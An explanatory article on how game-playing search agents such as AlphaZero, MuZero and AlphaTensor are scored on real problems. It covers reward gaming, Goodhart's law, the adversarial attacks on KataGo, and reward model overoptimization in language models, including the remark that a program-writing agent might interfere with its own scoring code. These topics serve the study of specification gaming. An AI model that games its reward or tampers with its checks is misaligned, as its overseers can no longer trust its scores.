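# How search agents built for games are scored on real problems, and how those scores can be gamed

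## Search agents and the reward a game gives them

A search agent is a program that chooses its actions by exploring many possible continuations, usually guided by a neural network trained on the program's own earlier attempts. The best known is AlphaZero, which the London laboratory DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report that AlphaZero, given only the rules and starting from random play, beat a champion program in each game within 24 hours. It lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship. Earlier game programs were mostly specialists, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on the subject, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that one program design can be both general and strong.

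That generality led to uses outside games. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) describes work on circuit design, sorting routines, video compression for YouTube and job scheduling in Google's data centers. In experimental trials of the scheduling, AlphaZero cut the share of underused hardware by up to 19%. A repointed agent is a search agent whose method was developed for games and whose designers have recast a real problem as a game so that the method can run on it.

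Someone recasting a real problem as a game has to choose a number to stand for winning, a choice that chess never required. This number is the reward, and training pushes it up. Sometimes the reward rises while the quality that the designers meant to measure stays the same or falls. Researchers call this gaming the reward, a phrase that doesn't imply intent on the program's part.

### How AlphaZero picks a move

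AlphaZero's neural network takes in a board position and produces a policy and a value. The policy gives every possible move a probability, which serves as a first guess at the moves worth examining. In chess, the policy covers 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. (The set of moves an agent can make is its action space.) The value is a single number that estimates the final result from this position, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. People often speak of a policy network and a value network, although in AlphaZero the two share most of their layers.

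AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. The search builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. In each simulation, the program walks down from the root, picking moves for both sides, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, and the network estimates its value. The program then adds one visit to each move along the path and uses the new value to update that move's average. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs of this type, which judged a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses the value network instead. It ran 800 simulations for each move during training.

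Everything depends on how the program picks moves on the way down. If it always followed the highest average, it would never find out that a move it had tried once and disliked was in fact the best. If it spread its visits evenly, it would waste most of them. The solution is to add a bonus for neglected moves. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's agent AlphaTensor, give the rule in its simplest form. At each position, the program takes the move *a* with the highest

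score(*a*) = Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + n(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the average value of the simulations that went through move *a*, P(*a*) is the move's policy probability, n(*a*) is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts relative to the value.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1, N is 64 and c is 1.25, so c · √N is 10.

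| Move | Average value Q | Policy P | Visits n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 49 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 14 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The next simulation goes through C, the move with the worst value and the lowest probability, because the search has barely explored it. If the new evaluation is 0.10, C's average drops to 0.20, its bonus shrinks to about 0.34, and its score of 0.54 is far below A's. If the evaluation is 0.90 instead, C's average rises to 0.60 and its score to about 0.94, so that single result is enough to keep the search on C's branch.

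A move's Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has examined below it. Traditional chess engines use minimax, which assumes best play by both sides and passes a single position's evaluation up to the root. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks better because the networks' errors tend to cancel across a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the root.

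### Training on the search's own results

When a game ends, the program learns from the visit counts, which record how often the search tried each move, and from the result, which the rules of the game determine. Training moves the policy toward each move's share of the visits. If 600 of 800 simulations went through move A, 160 through B and 40 through C, the target is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, compared with the network's initial 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training also moves the value *v* toward the actual result *z* by reducing the squared error (z − v)². The updated network then plays both sides of further games. In chess, the program played 44 million games in nine hours.

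The loop works because the search usually plays better than the network does alone. The network improves by imitating the search, and the improved network then makes the search better. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the value estimates must be accurate enough for the search to concentrate its visits on moves that really are better. Only *z* anchors those estimates, so if a faulty referee supplied *z*, no other part of the loop would correct the referee's errors. The value network would come to predict the referee's verdicts, errors included, and the search would steer toward positions that the referee overrates.

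### MuZero and planning in a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game at every step. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) write in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that it uses them to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognize the end of the game. Their program, MuZero, uses a model learned from experience for all three.

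The model has three parts. A representation function turns what the program has observed, such as the board or the last frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and a predicted immediate reward. A prediction function gives the policy and value for any hidden state. During training, the program rolls the model forward five steps along a sequence of moves it actually played, and adjusts all three parts so that the predictions match the search's policies, the later outcomes and the observed rewards. The hidden state need not resemble a board. Inside the search tree, MuZero may follow illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, because the program checks the real rules only at the root.

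MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, which have no opponent to model and award points during play. In Go, searching with MuZero's learned model worked as well as searching with the exact rules, even at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest may be due to a less accurate model.

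MuZero uses its learned model only for planning. Its training rewards come from the real game, so a plan that works only in the model gets no reward when the program tries it.

### What a board game supplies

Chess has exact rules, so a search agent can determine whether any move is legal in any position and, if it is, what position follows.

A game also gives a final result that almost nobody disputes. Silver and colleagues had to add some small conventions, which anyone can inspect. They scored overlong chess and shogi games as draws, and overlong Go games by a fixed counting method.

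A search agent also uses a simulator, which is any model, written by hand or learned, that predicts what would happen in the real system. For a board game the simulator is perfect, because a chess game played inside a computer is a real chess game. It also takes little compute to run. AlphaZero ran its 800 simulations for a chess move in about 40 milliseconds, although its nine hours of training used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips.

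Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ranked Reward* that self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength. If the opponent were much weaker or much stronger, the program would win or lose whatever it played, and the result wouldn't show which of its moves were good. An opponent also exploits mistakes. A trick that wins only because the opponent misses the right reply stops working once the network, which plays both sides, learns that reply.

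Self-play can leave some mistakes unpunished. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and won more than 97% of the games. Their programs did not play Go well, but they lured KataGo into serious blunders. The method was simple enough for human experts to copy, and it still worked against versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. KataGo's self-play had evidently not produced an opponent that punished those mistakes. Something similar happens in smaller games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested plain AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players bite squares off a grid and try to avoid the poisoned one. A computer can work out perfect play for both games, but the agent became strong without routinely finding it.

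None of this counts as gaming the reward. KataGo's opponents won under the rules, and missing a win in Connect Four is a real mistake. A flawless reward guarantees that a higher score is a better result, but it doesn't determine how good the agent becomes.

### When the game has only one player

Most real problems have no adversary, but the algorithm needs little change to handle them. According to *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), the value network in a single-player AlphaZero predicts a return (the total of future rewards) instead of a win or a loss, and the rest stays the same. What the problem supplies to the algorithm can change much more.

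In every case, the opponent is missing. Laterre and colleagues built a substitute for the opponent in bin packing, the problem of fitting a set of boxes into the smallest possible container. Their agent compared each packing with its own 250 most recent scores and received +1 for beating the 75th percentile and −1 for falling short, with ties settled at random. On problems with ten boxes, it learned faster and reached a higher final score than the same agent trained on raw scores. One likely reason is that a perfect packing had a raw score of 1.0 and the next best had 0.96, a difference too small to learn much from. Laterre and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that a low rank may only mean that the set of boxes was hard to pack.

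Competing against its own past scores gives a single-player agent a curriculum but doesn't protect it from a bad reward. In Go, an opponent looks for the flaw in a move and exploits it. A record of past scores is only a threshold, and it rises with anything that raises the score, whether the improvement is real or an artifact of the scoring.

Only some real problems offer the other things a game supplies. AlphaTensor, which looks for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, keeps exact rules, a simulator that needs little computation and an indisputable result, since all its moves are arithmetic. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, built MuZero-RC to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video. The video encoder has no usable equations, so the search has to plan in a learned model. Chip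 layout lacks a fast way to score a layout. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed hundreds of thousands of scored examples, but the industry's design tools take many hours, and sometimes more than a day, to evaluate one.

Their system, now known as AlphaChip, often appears in lists alongside AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* likens it to them because it treats layout as "a kind of game". In the 2020 paper, a policy network places the large components one at a time, and a standard training method, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the network toward placements that scored well. This method has no tree search, so AlphaChip is not strictly a search agent, but it belongs in the comparison because its training maximizes a chosen number, as AlphaZero's does.

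### Kinds of score

Designers have replaced the result of a game with six broad kinds of score. AlphaDev, described in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), appears in two rows of the table because its reward combines a test of correctness with a measure of speed.

| Kind of score | Example | Where the number comes from | What a good score leaves open |
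|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | AlphaTensor (Fawzi and colleagues) | An algebraic identity that holds or fails | Speed on a given machine, numerical stability |
| Test suite | AlphaDev, correctness (Mankowitz and colleagues) | Comparison of outputs with expected outputs on chosen inputs | Behavior on other inputs |
| Physical measurement | AlphaDev, speed (Mankowitz and colleagues) | Running time on real processors | Other processors and workloads |
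| Constraint | MuZero-RC (Mandhane and colleagues) | Video quality, subject to a limit on bitrate | Whether viewers agree with the quality formula |
| Proxy metric | AlphaChip (Mirhoseini and colleagues) | Approximate wire length and congestion | Power, speed and area of the finished chip |
| Simulator | MuZero (Schrittwieser and colleagues) | Rewards and values that a learned model predicts during the search | Whether the real system behaves as the model predicts |

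A verifier, such as a proof checker, is a procedure that decides whether an output meets a stated condition. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, an AlphaZero-inspired agent trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A proxy metric is an easy-to-compute measurement that training optimizes in place of the quality people want.

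The network does not influence how most of these scores are calculated. Liu (2026) observes in *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* that systems such as AlphaTensor and AlphaDev learn what to propose but do not learn a definition of correctness. This is a safeguard because an agent cannot satisfy an equation with a persuasive but wrong answer, though it leaves whoever wrote the condition responsible for getting it right.

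### Specification gap, measurement noise, model error

A score can mislead for different reasons, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

A specification gap is the difference between the condition a verifier checks and the condition people wanted. It can exist even when the verifier works perfectly. For example, AlphaDev's correctness check for a routine that decodes stored data used 80 inputs covering common uses. A program that failed on a rarer input could have passed every test, though this is not evidence of a bug in the routine AlphaDev found. Proxy metrics have the same kind of gap by design. Chips with short wires tend to be fast and efficient, but short wires don't guarantee either.

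The usual way to detect such a gap is a held-out metric, a measure of quality that the agent did not train on. In a small example from Liu's own work, Liu tuned Shellsort, a sorting method whose speed depends on a list of numbers, by adjusting the start of that list on 30 sorting tasks. The version from round 18 of the search scored best on those tasks. Tests on a separate set of tasks showed that it fitted the 30 slightly too closely, so Liu kept the version from round 12.

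Measurement noise is the scatter in repeated scores of the same output. A program's running time varies with whatever else the machine is doing, so Mankowitz and colleagues timed a program 1,000 times and used the fifth percentile, because interruptions almost always slow a program down. Repeated timing reduces noise but doesn't close a specification gap, because it doesn't check whether the program is correct.

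Model error arises when a simulator or a value network predicts something that would not happen. In a long plan the errors can compound, since each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. Repeating a prediction does not help, because MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic and returns the same wrong answer every time. Testing against the real system helps if it covers the states the search reaches. In MuZero-RC, the actual encoder compresses the video and supplies the final quality and size, so a plan that relied on the model's mistakes scores badly and becomes a training example. If the simulator also awards the final score, those mistakes are not corrected, and the agent can settle on behavior that the simulator allows but the real system does not, which is known as simulator exploitation.

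## Why stronger search finds the errors in a score

A search agent keeps the candidate with the highest score. A candidate can score high because it is good or because its score is too high for its quality, and an agent that compares more candidates finds more of both kinds. Whether the extra search helps depends on how the errors in the score are distributed.

### The best of N candidates

Suppose a candidate's true quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Its score is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance s². The score is as likely to underrate a random candidate as to overrate it.

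Now let a search score N candidates and keep the top one. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 1 + s². If m(N) stands for the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's expected score is

E[score] = √(1 + s²) · m(N)

Quality contributes 1 of the 1 + s² units of variance. For normal distributions, this means that a candidate with score *u* has an expected quality of *u* / (1 + s²). Applying that to the winner gives

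E[quality] = m(N) / √(1 + s²)

For N = 1,000, m(N) is about 3.24. If s = 1, so that error varies as much as quality does, the winner's score averages 4.6 and its quality 2.3. Half of the winning score is error, even though the errors of all 1,000 candidates average about zero. With an error-free score, the same search would have found a candidate with a quality of 3.24 on average.

More search still helps. With s = 1, the winner's expected quality is 1.1 for ten candidates and 2.7 for 10,000. The returns diminish, because the maximum grows roughly like √(2 ln N) for large N, but never turn negative. This kind of noise makes the winner worse than its score suggests and wastes some of the search.

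Smith and Winkler named the disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and studied it in decision analysis, where someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With ten options, it averages 1.54.

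A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows that the result doesn't need normal distributions. The proof compares the winner, which is the option with the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's difference averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

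Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, their original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure to 0.54 because of an error in their simulation. The best option is chosen 73% of the time in that example.

Errors that all the options share do less damage to a search than errors that differ from one option to the next. If several plans for developing an oil field rest on the same estimate of the oil in the ground, a mistake in that estimate moves every plan's value together and gives none of them an advantage.

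Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. In the normal model above, that means dividing each score by 1 + s². This corrects the forecast, but it can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a candidate that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 2.4, while one that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of only 1. Ben-Haim objects that the correction needs probability distributions for the true values and the errors, and that it isn't clear where to get them.

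### When the errors sit in unusual designs

Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an odd design that the scoring formula mishandles, so it always scores 10 although its quality is only average (0). The other 999 behave as before, with s = 1.

| Candidates searched | Score, noise only | Quality, noise only | Score, with odd designs | Quality, with odd designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
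| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

A search of 100 candidates usually misses the odd designs and does nearly as well as before. A search of 10,000 almost certainly finds one, and picks it because it scores higher than every ordinary design. The score keeps rising down the table, while the quality rises and then falls sharply. If the odd designs were worse than average, the longest search would do worse than a random pick.

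Testing the score on random candidates would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no odd designs, and among ordinary designs the score correlates with quality at about 0.7. Evidence from ordinary layouts that short wires go with good chips has the same limitation.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general version of this contrast. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as *x* grows. If that chance is 1/x³, for example, one candidate in 1,000 has an error above 10, while only about one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5 if quality is normally distributed. A candidate that scores above 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary candidate with a huge error. If errors are normal instead and s = 1, a candidate that scores 10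 most likely has 5 points of quality and 5 of error.

Their theorems describe what happens when a search accepts only candidates scoring above a threshold and the threshold keeps rising. If the error is independent of quality, meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the accepted candidates falls back to the overall average. If the error is independent, its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper bound, expected quality grows without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors seem to violate it. A flaw in a scoring formula usually favors a certain kind of design, and designs of that kind may well be better or worse than average.

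El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

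When a score is noisy, as in the first calculation, selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches candidates for which the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. One cause is a formula that is too simple: a straight line may fit the observed cases well because the terms it leaves out are small there, but selection then moves toward cases where those terms are large. Another cause is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Examples include the odd designs in the table, and simulator exploitation when an agent finds states absent from a learned simulator's training data.

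Causal Goodhart requires an action that changes the measure or breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without teaching students more. For a search agent, the risk depends on the action space. An agent that only chooses numbers for a formula cannot alter the formula, but one that writes programs may be able to interfere with the code that scores them.

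In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goals responds to the choice of measure. In the story behind the term "cobra effect", colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The difference between noise and an extreme case matters most when choosing a remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian correction handles it. It calls extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate, because behavior can change sharply with little warning. In the table, dividing every score by 2 would give correct forecasts for the ordinary designs but would still rank the odd ones first.

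### What the attacks on KataGo found

The attacks on the Go program KataGo are the best-documented case of training that finds the errors in a game-playing network. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's policy network to choose KataGo's replies, so the tree contained the moves KataGo was likely to make, including bad ones.

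The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned a different attack. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's value network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary still loses to human amateurs.

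Deeper search reduced KataGo's losses but did not end them. The adversary's win rate fell from 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately with more search, probably because a deeper tree gets closer to the capture itself, where the rules determine the result and no estimate is needed. The adversary found the weakness by training over many games, and searching further ahead during a game brought it no benefit beyond 600 visits.

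KataGo's learned estimate of who was winning was wrong in some positions, and the adversary learned to steer games toward them. The rule for winning was exact, so the final result exposed the mistake. When a game-playing agent is applied to a real problem and its final score is a learned estimate, it also trains toward whatever the estimate overrates, but there is no exact result at the end to expose the mistake.

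Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary plays Go badly and was modeling KataGo instead of the program it was playing. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates are weak evidence of how often learned scores fail outside Go.

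### Attempts at defense

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack had already begun. This defeated the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. The adversary began winning again after further training against the defended networks.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own defense, after more than twice as much of the special training. The second alternated attack and defense for nine rounds, training each new version of KataGo to beat the latest adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate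 distant points directly.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 (Wang and colleagues) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (Tseng and colleagues) | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (Tseng and colleagues) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (Tseng and colleagues) | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
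| KataGo after nine rounds (Tseng and colleagues) | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds (Tseng and colleagues) | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer (Tseng and colleagues) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then forbids the recapture it needs. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. Human players hardly notice the differences between them, but a network that had learned to handle one variation often failed on the next.

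The defenses partly worked. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the defended network's computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Learning to resist any one known attack also took little computation; over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Since the transformer failed too, they suspect that the weakness comes from self-play.

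Each repair fixed little beyond the failures it targeted. Adding known failures to the training data of a learned score removes those failures, but the next search may find similar ones.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Unlike the Go experiments, studies of language models have measured how true quality changes as optimization grows stronger. Many language models are trained using a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer.

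Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimized against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, much like the search in the calculation above.

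With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues expressed the amount of optimization as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized behavior has moved from the original. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

R(*d*) = *d* · (α − β*d*)

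where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If a proxy peaked at 1,000 answers and the formula held that far, it would take about 50 billion answers to lose the whole gain. Sampling is a mild form of optimization in this respect, and reinforcement learning can move much further from the original behavior.

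Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues derive the same division by 1 + s² as above and point out that with only this noise, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did. The proxies must also have had other errors, such as extremal ones. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

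A common safeguard is to penalize KL divergence so that the model stays close to its original behavior. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no more than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that the safeguard can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. A model can then reach any average reward with almost no divergence by producing rare extreme outputs, while its true quality stays at the original level. But in the two open reward models they examined, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found only small gains. This makes complete failure less likely for those two models, though light-tailed rewards don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

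Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from the preference data, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. A simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

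Later work asks how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimization has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The team tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, and the best gold scores did grow about that slowly. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well (the formulas explained 99.0% and 99.2% of the variation), while the larger proxies favored the square root.

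Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimization to picking the best of many normal draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the calculation that opened this section. But their data are about text, and their experiments use another model's scores as the ground truth. The values of α and β for a language reward model can't be applied to wirelength or a learned simulator, because their errors have other causes. An exact algebraic check has no scoring error for a search to select, though it can still leave a specification gap.

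The most direct way to test a score on a particular real problem is to copy Gao and colleagues' design by running searches of several strengths, measuring the true quality of each winner, and looking for the point where quality stops improving with the score. In chip layout, that means fully evaluating the winners from both short and long searches. Evaluating random layouts is not enough, since they may include none of the designs that a long search would choose.

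## Exact algebraic checks in AlphaTensor

AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible, and its score comes from exact arithmetic. The standard method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen published one that takes seven.

Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two large matrices, a program can cut each into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and use it again for each product of blocks. If a method multiplies *n*×*n* matrices with *R* multiplications, the number of operations needed to multiply *N*×*N* matrices this way grows like *N* to the power log*ₙ* *R*. This exponent is 3 for the school method and log₂ 7, about 2.81, for Strassen's.

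### TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues recast the search as a single-player game called TensorGame. Its board is a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers, that records which products are added to give each entry of the result. The entries of the first matrix are labelled *a*, those of the second *b* and those of the result *c*. The tensor has one cell for every combination of an *a*, a *b* and a *c*. The cell holds 1 if the product of the *a* and the *b* is a term in the sum for the *c*, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, eight of the 64 cells hold a 1. Two of the eight are in the layer for c₁₂, because c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

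A move consists of three lists of coefficients, *u*, *v* and *w*, and represents one multiplication. The method adds up the *a*'s with weights *u* and the *b*'s with weights *v*, multiplies the two sums, and adds the result to the outputs with weights *w*. On the board, the program subtracts *uᵢvⱼwₖ* from each cell (*i*, *j*, *k*). The subtracted values form a rank-one tensor. The player wins when every cell is zero. Each move earns a reward of −1, so the score of a finished game is the negative of the number of multiplications.

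The school method clears one cell per move and scores −8. Strassen's method scores −7 with these moves:

| Move | Product | Outputs it goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | +c₁₁, +c₂₂ |
| 2 | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | +c₂₁, −c₂₂ |
| 3 | a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | +c₁₂, +c₂₂ |
| 4 | a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | +c₁₁, +c₂₁ |
| 5 | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | −c₁₁, +c₁₂ |
| 6 | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | +c₂₂ |
| 7 | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | +c₁₁ |

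Only moves 3 and 5 affect the layer for c₁₂. If the player makes move 5 first, three cells in that layer change as follows, and the rest stay at zero:

| Cell in the c₁₂ layer | Start | After move 5 | After move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁b₁₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁₁b₂₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| a₁₂b₂₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Move 5 puts the unwanted product a₁₁b₂₂ into c₁₂, and move 3 removes it. After all seven moves, every cell on the board is zero. A zero means that the method gives one product the correct coefficient in one output. This check doesn't depend on the values of the *a*'s and *b*'s, so 64 equations between whole numbers prove the method correct for every pair of 2×2 matrices, which no number of test inputs could do. For 4×4 matrices there are 4,096 equations. The *a*'s always stay to the left of the *b*'s, so the proof also holds when the entries are themselves matrices, as the block method requires.

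Conversely, any way of multiplying matrices with *R* multiplications gives a decomposition of the tensor into *R* rank-one terms, as Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) note in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2*. TensorGame therefore accepts only correct methods, and it excludes a correct method only if the coefficients fall outside the allowed set.

Winning is hard because most interesting sizes have more than 10¹² possible moves. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million practice tensors for the network by adding up random rank-one terms, so a solution to each was known in advance. They also used optimistic value estimates in the search instead of average ones, because only the best game matters. An overrated position wastes search time, but it can't make a wrong method count as a win.

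### Whole-number coefficients and the move limit

If AlphaTensor could choose any decimal coefficients, rounding would rarely leave a remainder of exactly zero. The check would have to accept remainders below some tolerance, and a search could exploit that. Take two different unit vectors *x* and *y* at right angles, and the tensor

x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x

where ⊗ builds a rank-one tensor from its three vectors. An exact solution needs three moves. But for any small number ε, the two terms

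(1/ε) · (x + εy)⊗(x + εy)⊗(x + εy) − (1/ε) · x⊗x⊗x

add up to the same tensor plus an error no larger than ε in any cell. With ε = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01, a player could win in two moves with a method that gives slightly wrong answers and has coefficients of 1,000.

AlphaTensor needs no tolerance because it takes its coefficients from a small set of integers, such as {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set may exclude efficient methods. Exact fractions would also need no tolerance. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which describes an open problem and the format for solutions, allows "1/2" but not "0.5".

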